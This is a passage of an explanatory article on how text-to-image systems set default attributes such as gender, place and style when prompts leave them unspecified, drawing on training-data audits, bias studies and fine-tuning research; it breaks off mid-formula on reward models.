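# How text-to-image systems fill in what a prompt leaves out

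## What a short prompt leaves open, and the steps from prompt to image

A text-to-image system takes a written request, called a prompt, and returns a picture to match it. The first modern such model, alignDRAW, came from the University of Toronto in 2015 and produced images of 32 by 32 pixels. The public began using these systems widely in 2022, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

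An image must show details that a short prompt leaves out. Someone who types "a photo of a doctor" gets back one particular doctor, of some apparent age and sex, in some room, under some light, though the prompt mentions none of these. An attribute is any visual property that can take several values, such as perceived gender, colour, setting or style. An underspecified prompt leaves open attributes that the image must show. A system's default for an attribute is the value, or the spread of values, it produces when the prompt does not mention that attribute.

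Nearly every prompt is underspecified. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, and they sort the omissions by kind. Some details are so ordinary that nobody thinks to write them down, such as the fact that the people in a picture wear clothes. Others concern light, texture, perspective or visual style. Some vary by country, such as the look of the banknotes and the side the steering wheel is on in "a man counting money in a car". Others are objects that the scene implies, such as a cutting tool in "a monkey cutting a cake".

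The prompt "a photo of a doctor" leaves many details open. "Photo" narrows the style but could mean a studio portrait or a snapshot. The prompt doesn't specify the doctor's face, skin, hair or clothes, and the clothes depend on the country and the kind of medicine. It also leaves open whether the image includes a stethoscope, a patient or a window. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) used a similar list to build a research dataset, instructing a language model to write prompts that omitted attributes such as gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, clothing colour, the number of people, background, viewpoint and time of day.

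### Ambiguous prompts, and prompts the system does not follow

Ambiguity is a separate problem from missing detail. In "The man picked up the bat", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, the bat may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The writer presumably meant one of these, and a system that shows the other has got the request wrong. "A photo of a doctor" has more or less one reading (leaving aside holders of doctorates), but it doesn't specify the doctor's age, gender or clothing. A young woman in scrubs satisfies it as fully as an old man in a tweed jacket, and no single image can be wrong about details the prompt leaves out.

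Failure to follow a prompt is a different problem, because the prompt specifies an attribute and the image contradicts it. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) names the two cases separately. It uses "attribute misalignment" when the user asks for a detail and the model renders it wrongly, and "attribute hallucination" when the user asks for "a doctor" and gets a man in a white coat, or asks for a wedding cake and gets a tall white tiered one. The second term is a little harsh for a single image, since it covers any attribute that the prompt does not imply, and a photograph of a doctor has to have some such attributes. The pattern to watch for is repetition, when many images show the same man in the same coat.

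The distinction matters in practice because adding words to an underspecified prompt helps only if the system follows them. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Alibaba's Qwen-Image model. They wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same scene, but one leaves an attribute open, one names the stereotypical value and one names its opposite. The model returned a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still returned a man in every image they sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

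Across the benchmark, 52% of the images from open prompts showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. Dai and colleagues had kept only those scenes, out of 4,705 candidates, in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so these are not general rates. The rates also depend on which AI model labels the images; with a second labelling model, they were 37% and 3.5%. The results for explicit requests are more telling, because they show that a strong default also makes it harder to get something else by asking for it. In scenes where all three images from the open prompt showed the stereotype, 97% of requests for the stereotype succeeded, compared with 54% of requests for its opposite. In scenes where none of the three did, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time. Two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, also had strong defaults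 on the same open prompts, each averaging above 3 on a stereotype scale from 0 to 5.

### The route from prompt to image

The current products in late 2026 are OpenAI's Images 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 3, announced on 8 December in Alessio and Segaran's *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (2026). Much of the older research concerns systems that have since been retired. OpenAI set 12 May 2026 as the retirement date for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. To study how a model works internally, researchers mostly use models they can download, such as Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image.

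Products differ in detail, but a request to a system built on a diffusion model, the most common design, passes through roughly these parts:

interface → prompt revision → prompt filter → text encoder → initial noise → denoising steps → decoder → output filter

The interface is the app or programming connection (API) through which the user sends the prompt, and it has its own settings. OpenAI's API returns one image by default, and its "complexity" field, which controls how much the model plans before rendering, defaults to high. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* that one prompt in Google's Gemini app can produce up to four images side by side, or ten for some paying subscribers.

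Next, in many products, a language model rewrites the prompt. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the user asks for a grey tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, describes both animals as "cute and friendly", and specifies a warm and heartwarming style. This resolves an ambiguity, since the scarf might have been the cat's, and adds a mood the user left open. *Lens* (2026), which describes a research model, includes the instructions for its own rewriter. They forbid changes to anything the user explicitly described but permit "reasonable visual details" that help make the image concrete. For the doctor, a reasonable detail might be a white coat or a gender.

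The prompt filter checks the request against the provider's rules, and may do so at several points. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before a request reaches the image model, then a monitor that examines all text and images going into the generation tool. A request that fails either check produces no picture.

The text encoder then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and its neighbours. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) worked with two types of model. Stable Diffusion uses an encoder like CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, while the newer SANA takes its vectors from a language model.

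The image starts as noise, an array of random numbers. A number called the seed determines that array, so the same seed, prompt and settings normally give the same image, and a new seed gives a new one. A single image therefore gives little evidence of a default. Dai and colleagues used three seeds for every prompt to distinguish a consistent tendency from a chance result.

The denoising network then turns the noise into an image. To train it, developers take an image with its caption, add a known amount of random noise, and have the network estimate the noise. In the notation of Zaleska and colleagues, training minimises

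L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, p, t)‖² ]

where ε is the noise that the developers added, xₜ is the noisy image at step t, p is the caption, and ε̂ is the network's estimate. E stands for the average over many images, noise samples and steps. The formula asks only that the estimate be close to the true noise. It contains no term for how many doctors should be women.

To make a new picture, the system runs this in reverse. It starts from pure noise, subtracts part of what the network estimates to be noise, passes the result through the network again, and repeats this, often a few dozen times. Each pass is called a denoising step. The network receives the vectors from the text encoder at every step. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the process pushes the image towards the prompt. In Zaleska and colleagues' example, "a photo of flowers", the text doesn't specify colour, shape or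 background, so all three have to come from the random noise. They look for the layers of the network where such choices take shape.

Most diffusion systems do all this on a compressed version of the image, which already contains the doctor's face and surroundings before it is turned into pixels. A decoder, the other half of the network that did the compressing, expands it into pixels. Finally, an output filter checks the finished image and may withhold it. Users see only the images that pass, so the filter can also change the mix of images they see.

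Some systems produce the image differently. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced its DALL-E diffusion models with a generator that its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes as "embedded natively" in the language model GPT-4o. This generator is autoregressive, meaning it produces the image as a sequence of tokens, one after another, much as a language model produces text. The prompt leaves just as much open, but chance enters each time the model draws a token at random from a weighted list of possibilities, instead of through a single array of noise at the start.

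### Where the prompt runs out

A standard identity from probability theory makes the gap visible. Let a stand for an attribute that the prompt does not mention, for instance the doctor's perceived gender. Then

p(image | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × p(image | a, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σₐ means "sum over every value of a". The left side is the chance that the system returns a certain image, or kind of image, for this prompt. The factor p(a | prompt) is the share of the system's images for this prompt that show the value a, and it expresses the system's default as a number. The last factor is the chance of that image among those with the value a. The identity holds for both diffusion and autoregressive models.

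Changing one default also changes others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system asked for "a photo of a doctor" shows a man 70% of the time and a woman 30% of the time, and that 40% of its male doctors and 10% of its female doctors have grey hair. The share of grey-haired doctors is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31, or 31%. If the system moved to an even split of men and women and nothing else changed, that share would fall to 25%, even though the system has no setting for hair.

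The prompt does not fix p(a | prompt). Whether 50%, 70% or 95% of the images show men, they can all be photos of doctors, and nothing in the five words favours any of these mixes. But any system that returns images has some mix, whether or not anyone chose it, so something other than the prompt must set it. The candidates are the parts of the system already described and the data and training behind them. The formula does not determine which mix, if any, should be called neutral. If the user instead writes "a photo of a woman doctor", p(woman | prompt) should be close to 1, and any shortfall is a failure to follow the prompt.

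The letter a can also stand for a combination of attributes, and sometimes it has to, because counting each attribute separately can hide a missing combination. A system might show women in half its images and dark-skinned people in half, so that the counts for gender and skin colour both look even, and still never show a dark-skinned woman.

Expressing shares as odds makes it easier to follow a default through several parts of a system. The odds of an outcome are its share divided by the share of everything else, p / (1 − p). In the invented example, shares of 70% and 30% give odds of 2.33 to 1 in favour of a man. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a share, so 2.33 / 3.33 gives 0.7.

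Odds are useful because successive influences multiply them. If a later part of the system discards half of the pictures of women and none of the pictures of men, 70 men and 15 women remain from every 100 pictures. The odds double from 2.33 to 4.67, and the share of men rises from 70% to 82%. A second part with the same effect would double the odds again to 9.33, or a share of 90%. This regularity is hard to see in percentages. The same doubling raises a share of 50% to 67%, a gain of 17 points, but raises 95% only to 97%, so a reader who looked only at the points would think the influence much weaker in the second case.

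### An early study of the question

Researchers were measuring these defaults within months of the 2022 releases. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) examined prompts that describe a person's character, such as sincere or powerful, but not their body. The researchers wrote that a model has to "fill in the blanks" with whatever cultural knowledge it has picked up from its training data. They took 16 pairs of opposed traits, such as poor and wealthy or friendly and unfriendly, from a social psychology model of stereotypes, and asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for portraits of each kind of person. They collected 408 images per system, 12 for each trait word and 24 for plain "portrait of a person", all from October 2022. All three researchers then labelled every image for perceived gender, skin colour and age.

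Hutchinson and colleagues had suggested that a system might answer a vague prompt with a vague picture, such as a figure with its back to the camera. This rarely happened. The share of images in which at least one labeller saw no visible cues ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the system and the attribute. The design discouraged such pictures because the word "portrait" calls for a face, but much ordinary use also calls for one.

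For the plain prompt, DALL-E 2 tended to produce men, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion tended to produce women. All three leaned towards young faces and lighter skin, though DALL-E 2 leaned less towards lighter skin. The prompts differed slightly, so these results don't prove that the same prompt yields different defaults in different systems. Fraser and colleagues had to add the name of a film stock, Kodak Portra 400, to get usable colour photographs from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, the two systems that leaned towards women. The samples are also small. A system with an even split would still give 16 or more of one gender in 24 images about 15% of the time.

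The comparison between Midjourney and Stable Diffusion is cleaner because the prompts for both included the film stock. Over the full set of traits, Midjourney produced a range of ages, while Stable Diffusion produced mostly young, light-skinned faces, a difference that the wording of the prompts does not explain.

The trait words changed the results, though not always in the direction that research on stereotypes predicts. Midjourney produced more images of men for words such as "dominating" and more of women for "powerless" and "friendly". In all three systems, "poor" tended to produce images of darker-skinned men. Contrary to the authors' hypothesis, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion linked words such as "threatening" with lighter skin. This does not fit well with the theory that the models simply reproduce society's stereotypes.

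Fraser and colleagues called their results preliminary and offered several possible causes. People who write captions tend to leave out what they take for granted. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were meant to produce attractive art, and Western art has long favoured young and female subjects. OpenAI had already modified DALL-E 2 to diversify its images of people when the prompt was underspecified, which may be why skin colours were more evenly distributed in its output. The researchers left open how much of the bias came from the training data, the architecture or the model's parameters.

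## How training images and their captions set the starting defaults

Researchers can check how much of a default in Stable Diffusion comes from the training data because its developers trained the early versions on LAION, a set of public lists that pair web images with their attached text. That text is usually the "alt text" that a site's author supplies for readers who can't see the picture. The training data for DALL-E and Google's Imagen remain private, so audits of LAION are direct evidence only about open models.

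### People, places and styles in the data

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, counted the people in one of these lists, which originally held about 400 million pairs. They used software to find people in the images, dropped anyone too small to judge, and labeled the remaining 200 million with purpose-built classifiers. Men made up 42% and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. The largest racial or ethnic group was White, at about 28%, roughly four times the next largest, Black. More than half the people had no clear label for race or ethnicity, and the other labels are rough. The classifier's agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the two annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65.

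Men make up about 55% of the people with a clear label, a fairly mild imbalance. The imbalance is much stronger in images captioned with particular words. When Girrbach and colleagues took only images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than usual, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern tripled. The overall count of men and women is therefore a poor guide to who will appear for a given prompt.

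Geography is more lopsided. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) picked 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, roads and flags, and took up to a million captions for each from three English-language collections. They used a language model and a geographical database to match place names in the captions to countries, and a classifier to discard images that didn't show the thing. Of the captions that named a place, 48% referred to places in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to places in African countries and 1.8% to places in South American countries. In Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION, a country's share correlated closely with the size of its economy (0.84) and only weakly with its population (0.26).

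Part of this comes from using English captions. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%. A developer who keeps only English captions discards much of the web's material on South America before training starts.

A country can also appear often in a dataset without being shown in much variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its images are mostly mountains, scenic views and bridges, while the Mexican ones cover a wider range of subjects.

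Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, had already found a similar skew in what models produce. They asked people in different countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well generated images of common nouns reflected their surroundings. They report that prompts naming no country gave too many images typical of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. The later audit makes the training data a plausible source of this skew, but the evidence has a large gap because 55% of Re-LAION's English captions name no place. That share is 20% for flags and 83% for kitchens.

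Developers also decide how to combine collections, and that affects style. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, describe these decisions for a model that learned only from public data. They began with 12 collections totalling 168 million images, of which 98 million came from a single archive of photographs, YFCC. Giving every collection equal weight produced better benchmark scores, so in the main training stage of the final model, with 11 collections, that archive's share fell from more than half to about 9%. Three of the 11 consist of pictures from other image generators, including Midjourney. Over a quarter of the training images therefore have the look of earlier AI art, and a prompt that doesn't name a style will presumably inherit some of it. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights by how well the model followed prompts, made attractive pictures and rendered text. None of those tests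 measures defaults. (Other developers also select images by an aesthetic score, and many remove unsafe ones.)

### What captions leave out

A text-to-image model learns from images and captions together, so counting images is not enough to predict its defaults. When a prompt asks for a doctor without mentioning gender, the closest training examples are photos of doctors with captions that don't mention it either. Those photos may differ from the rest, because people tend to mention what strikes them as unusual. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that LAION captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

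A short calculation gives the effect on the default. Take all the training photos of doctors. Let p(a) be the share that show the value a, and let r(a) be the rate at which the captions of those photos mention the attribute. The photos that show a without a mention of it then make up p(a) × (1 − r(a)) of the total. Calling a caption silent when it doesn't mention the attribute,

p(a | caption silent on a) ∝ p(a) × (1 − r(a))

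The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products for all values gives shares that add up to 100%. The table shows this calculation for the doctor, with invented numbers.

| Photos of doctors (invented numbers) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all photos | 60% | 40% |
| Captions that state the sex | 5% | 40% |
| Photos with silent captions, as a share of all photos | 57% | 24% |
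| Share among photos with silent captions | 70% | 30% |

The third row adds up to 81%, and 0.57 / 0.81 is about 0.70. A model that reproduced these photos faithfully would show men as 70% of doctors, the default assumed in the earlier example, even though men appear in only 60% of its training photos. The captions raise the odds of a man rather than a woman from 1.5 to 2.38, a factor of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58.

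How far captions shift the default depends only on the ratio between the rates at which they omit the sex of men and of women. If captions stated the sex of 40% of the men and 40% of the women, the default would stay at 60%. If they stated the more common sex at a higher rate, the default would move towards the less common one. The calculation assumes that the model reproduces the mix it learned from and that the user's prompt resembles the captions that omit sex.

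The same effect may apply to places. A caption may be more likely to name the city when the kitchen is in Lagos than when it is in Ohio. If so, the 83% of kitchens whose captions name no place are more skewed towards places like Ohio than the audit's figures suggest.

### How much the model adds to the data

Seshadri and colleagues came across this pattern while looking into a puzzle. Training pushes a model to match its data, yet several earlier studies had reported that models exaggerate the biases in it. They took 62 occupations and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 make 500 images for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison they sampled 500 training images per occupation whose captions contained the word. A classifier judged the perceived gender of each face, and the researchers kept only images with a single face and a confident result. For each occupation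 they then calculated

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the engineers in training are women and 10% of those in the output are, A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. They left out occupations whose lean reversed between training and output.

The average was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification, but it shrank as the output was compared with training captions that were more like the prompts.

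| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that contains the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar in wording to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar in wording and without gender words | 4.35 points |

Engineers are an example of the first drop. Women were 25% of engineers in the training images overall, 40% where the caption contained a gender word and 10% where it didn't. From these figures, captions must have stated the gender of 80% of the women but only 40% of the men. As a result, men outnumbered women 3 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 in images whose captions had no gender word. The engineers in the model's output were also 10% women, almost exactly matching that second group.

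Using training captions worded like the prompt also removes other differences between the training images and the generated ones, such as the jobs they show. Training images captioned with the word "president" included the heads of business associations and a basketball team's president of operations, whereas the prompt produced heads of state, often American ones.

In a last test, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure makes the model look a little better than it should, because many of the captions state the gender, and the model followed the stated gender 98% of the time. With captions that had no gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

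About two-thirds of the apparent amplification, 8.2 of the 12.6 points, thus came from comparing short prompts with captions unlike them. The remaining amplification varied with the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues suspect it comes from subtler mismatches that their method didn't remove. The text encoder may also contribute, but its training data are private.

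This doesn't weaken the default, since someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten. It does change the likely remedy, because a developer who blamed the denoising network would be fixing the wrong part. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the word "amplification" assumes a baseline. Comparing a model's output with real-world statistics, as some studies do, can't show whether the model exaggerated its data or copied data that were already skewed.

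For a broader test, Girrbach and colleagues took about 2,300 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they compared the share of women in LAION-400M images whose captions contained it with the share in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight line through the results accounted for about 64% of the variation between words, even though the models were trained on a larger LAION list than the one in the audit. The data therefore largely predict which words lean towards women and which towards men. The models may still amplify these leans, since a model that exaggerated every lean in proportion would fit a straight line just as well. Girrbach and colleagues also counted captions that state the gender, which may account for some of the remaining variation. Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words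 with people who weren't white.

### Machine-written captions

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the DALL-E 3 paper, Betker, Goh and colleagues argued that image models ignore parts of a prompt because the web captions they are trained on are noisy and inaccurate. They trained a separate model to describe images in detail and used its descriptions as training text. *Paper Summary #12* (2024), a summary of the paper, says web captions typically omit details such as the sink in a kitchen, the stop sign by a road, and the number, position, colour and size of objects. The final mix was 95% machine-written captions and 5% originals, according to *DALLE 3 Explained*. Zeng and colleagues note that most text-to-image models since DALL-E 3 have used machine-written captions.

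In principle, a captioning model could undo the effect of selective silence by stating doctors' sex at the same rate for men and women, which would leave the default at 60% male. But such models also leave few captions that omit sex, so small differences between the two rates can shift the default a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the captions state the sex of 98% of male doctors and 96% of female ones. The doctors whose sex is omitted are then 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 of the total for men and 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 for women, so the default falls to 43% male. Swapping the two rates raises it to 75%, a difference of 32 percentage points.

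A captioning model can mention a person's gender in some captions and omit it in others. Girrbach and colleagues used one to describe every person in their audit, and of four sample captions they print, two say "a woman" and two say only "a person". Four captions are too few to establish a rate.

Long captions cause a second problem, because people still type short prompts. *CogView3* (2024), which describes another model trained on machine-written captions, calls this "an explicit misalignment between model training and inference". To measure the effect, Zeng and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same images with different proportions of long and short captions, all machine-written. They tested each version on GenEval, a set of short prompts that specify particular objects, colours and quantities. The version trained only on short captions scored 0.47 out of 1, compared with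 0.17 for the version trained only on long ones.

Repeating each prompt 12 times, which adds no information, raised that second score to 0.49, so length alone was evidently a large part of the problem. When a language model expanded the prompts into paragraphs, the score reached 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the version trained on short captions. Zeng and colleagues therefore kept the long captions and added a rewriting step, as many products do. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) had found a different compromise: training on a mixture of short and long machine-written captions improved results on every measure.

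These scores undermine the second assumption behind the silence calculation, although they don't measure defaults directly, because GenEval tests whether a model follows a prompt. If a model has never seen a caption as short as "a photo of a doctor", no group of training photos matches the prompt, and the mix of men and women depends on how the network generalises from longer text. Seshadri and colleagues had suggested rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, but most developers have instead lengthened the prompts to resemble the captions.

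### Gender defaults in newer models

Better captions have not removed strong defaults. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covers Stable Diffusion 3, whose developers used machine-written captions, along with two later Stable Diffusion models and two versions of Flux. The researchers wrote 3,217 prompts about "a person" of unstated gender: 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. They made 200 images per prompt with each model, varying the wording with phrases such as "someone" and "a friend". After removing images with no identifiable person, or with both men and women, they had 2.29 million left.

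Men were more common overall, especially in images of places and occupations. Women appeared in about 10% of images set in car parks and storage areas and 9% of those set in industrial workplaces. Among activities, they made up 88% for baby care and 68% for laundry, but 10% for watching films and 3% for mowing. Objects were more even, with about 40% women for most prompts. Occupations tended towards nearly all women or nearly all men, with 96% women for nursing jobs, about 1% for construction and close to none for installers.

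Some of these defaults reflect real differences in who does which jobs, though the researchers found that the models often exaggerate the imbalance in American workforce figures. Dentists are an exception. About 40% of American dentists are women, but in three of the five models at least 70% of the generated dentists were women. Most dental hygienists and dental assistants are women (over 90% in the United States), and the models may have extended that association to dentists. If bias can spread this way between words that often occur together, as Girrbach and colleagues say in their audit of LAION, the default for "doctor" could depend partly on photos of nurses.

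### What a model does and what it can do

A model with a lopsided default may be unable to produce the alternatives, or may just not produce them unprompted. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that distinguishes these cases. The test covers 30 kinds of everyday objects and animals, with 494 attributes, but not people. For each kind, it uses open prompts, such as "A table in a living room", and explicit prompts that add an attribute, such as metal. A second model then estimates the probability that each image shows each attribute.

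For a prompt p and a value a, the score S(p, a) is the average estimate for a minus the average estimate for the other values of the same attribute. A score near zero on an open prompt means that the images aren't skewed towards a. The "Does-It" measure is 1 minus the average absolute value of S over the open prompts, so a higher number means more even defaults. The "Can-It" measure is the average of S for the requested value over the explicit prompts, so a higher number means that the images match the requests more closely.

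In all four models tested, most tables were wooden, most aeroplanes were passenger planes and most birds were perched. At least some of the models could make glass tables, military aircraft and birds in flight when asked, so a more explicit prompt can override defaults of this kind.

Teotia and colleagues see a trade-off in which larger models follow instructions better but vary less by default. Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.815 on Does-It and 0.299 on Can-It, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, scored 0.799 and 0.374. The evidence is weak because the models also differ in data and design, the gap on Does-It is small, and the largest model, FLUX.1-dev, had the most uniform defaults but scored only 0.326 on Can-It.

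Models sometimes struggle to produce a feature on request even though they commonly produce it by default. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't specify the wings' position, but struggled to do so when the prompt specified closed wings.

Teotia and colleagues also examined a model trained only on a public collection of 12 million image-caption pairs. They scored its training images in the same way as its output, and the two sets of scores had a 0.85 correlation. Flying birds were a clear exception, as they were fairly common in the training images but rare in the output from open prompts. Adding more photos of birds in flight might therefore change little. The comparison didn't cover captions, which could explain the discrepancy if people usually mention that a bird is flying but seldom mention that it is perched.

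Generated images can also be less varied than the training data. Basu and colleagues asked an early Stable Diffusion model for 250 images of each of their 20 things in each country and measured their variety. Real training images with short captions were on average 2.7 times as diverse. The cars generated for India tended to be old and dilapidated, although the training photos of Indian cars showed many kinds.

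### The language of the prompt

The same request can have different defaults in different languages. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) gave the model MultiFusion two prompts with the same seed, identical except that one used the English word "doctor" and the other the German "Doktor". The two portraits are nearly the same except for the person's apparent gender.

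Friedrich and colleagues then tested five models in nine languages, using 3,630 prompts that covered 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, and generated 100 images for each prompt. They measured bias as how far, on average, one gender's share was from 50%. Every model was biased in every language it properly supported, though the amount varied. Switching MultiFusion from French to Spanish increased the bias substantially.

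The differences between languages didn't follow their grammar. French and Spanish treat job titles in much the same way, yet their results differed. German, French and Spanish normally use the masculine form of a job title when the person's gender is unknown, but prompts in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender, also gave skewed results. Differences in the training data are a possible explanation, since the countries in LAION's captions change so much with the language. Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, suggest that text encoders trained on several languages may also affect the cultural content of images.

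Friedrich and colleagues replaced job titles with neutral descriptions, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for an accountant. This reduced bias on average, but it stayed well above what chance would produce. The descriptions also led to more images of people at work against a detailed background and fewer close portraits. In German, they tried the gender star, which joins the masculine and feminine forms, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer. The text encoder splits that word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending, and the images often shifted towards women, as if the prompt had used the feminine form. Explicitly feminine titles produced almost only women, so these models, like those in DIMCIM, could depart from their defaults when the prompt specified it.

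A low bias score can be misleading when a model hasn't learned the language of the prompt. In such languages, scores dropped close to chance, but the images often had little to do with the prompt. An even split between men and women tells us little about how a model depicts accountants if the images don't show accountants. Results from commercial systems are harder to interpret because these systems may translate a prompt before the image model receives it. Friedrich and colleagues did not test DALL-E 3 or Imagen 3, and estimated that doing so would cost more than $30,000.

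## How fine-tuning and human preferences narrow the defaults

Training on web images teaches a model to make almost any kind of picture, including dull and badly framed ones. Developers then push it towards pictures that people like. They may drop training images with low aesthetic scores, train the model further on a small set of attractive photographs, or adjust it to produce images that score highly on a reward model, a second model that has usually learned to score images from people's choices between them. These steps can also settle what a doctor looks like, though developers don't design them to, because people who judge a picture respond to who and what is in it.

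### Selection by aesthetic score

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor gives an image a single score based on CLIP's numerical description of it, without using the caption. LAION, the non-profit behind the datasets of the same name, used it to select about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection. Researchers often use a stricter subset for fine-tuning, which has about 625,000 images with scores of 6.5 or more.

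Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, checked which identity words become more or less common in the captions as the threshold rises. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is

PMI = log [ p(word | score of at least 6.5) / p(word) ]

The measure is positive for words that are more common in the strict subset than in the whole selection, and negative for words that are rarer there. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of the words tested. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to be left out of the strict subset. In that subset, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 contained "gay", nine contained "transgender" and none contained "non-binary".

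This filter might move a male default towards women, but the evidence is indirect because the audit counted words, while the default for an open prompt depends mostly on images whose captions don't mention gender. The same problem applies to race. Captions that mentioned Asian or African people passed more often than those that mentioned European people, but Taylor and colleagues point out that captions may not mention that someone is white.

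The effect on style is clearer, because art collections come with labels that don't depend on captions. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. Cityscapes had a median score of 5.97, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, known for his Paris street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

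They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Five departments supplied 97% of the images that scored 6 or more, and none of the 6,191 images from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored that high. Some of this gap probably reflects the medium, since European sculpture also scored poorly and the predictor favours flat, figurative pictures. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the high-scoring images gets a larger share of realistic streets, landscapes and portraits, and less of everything else. The ratings behind the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

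### Tuning on two thousand photographs

*Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on just 2,000 images can change a model's look. Meta first trained the model on 1.1 billion image-caption pairs. To select the images for fine-tuning, the team started with billions and used automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and the number of likes, to reduce them to 200,000. Annotators with general training cut these to 20,000, and photography specialists chose the final 2,000.

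The guidelines for the specialists resembled a list of the systems' defaults. The desired features were compositions that follow the rule of thirds, light from an angle, vibrant colours with strong contrast, and a background that was uncluttered but not dull. Annotators had to avoid images with one dominant colour, unflattering angles, and flat or artificial lighting, so a photo of a doctor under a clinic's ceiling lights would probably not have qualified.

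The team fine-tuned the model for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images, or up to 480 passes over each photograph. They stopped early because longer training made the model worse at the full range of subjects. Annotators found the tuned model's images more appealing than the original's 82.9% of the time on a standard set of 1,600 prompts, and 91.2% of the time on 2,100 prompts based on real use.

Dai, Hou and colleagues believed the original model could already make such pictures, but only inconsistently. They wrote that "quality-tuning effectively restricts outputs to a high-quality subset", which deliberately narrows the defaults, at least for light, colour and framing. They acknowledged that their criteria were subjective and depended on culture. They checked that the model still followed prompts, but didn't measure whether its images of people had become less varied.

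### From choices between images to a score

Two thousand photographs can't cover every subject, and choosing them takes expert time. A reward model is trained on people's choices between images, and it can then predict their judgement of images that nobody has looked at. For Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind the reward model PickScore, users of a web app typed prompts and clicked on the image they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated images for fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, then ranked them. For HPS, annotators ranked groups of images, putting quality ahead of the match to the prompt.

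A standard way to turn such choices into numbers is to give each image a score r and assume that

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

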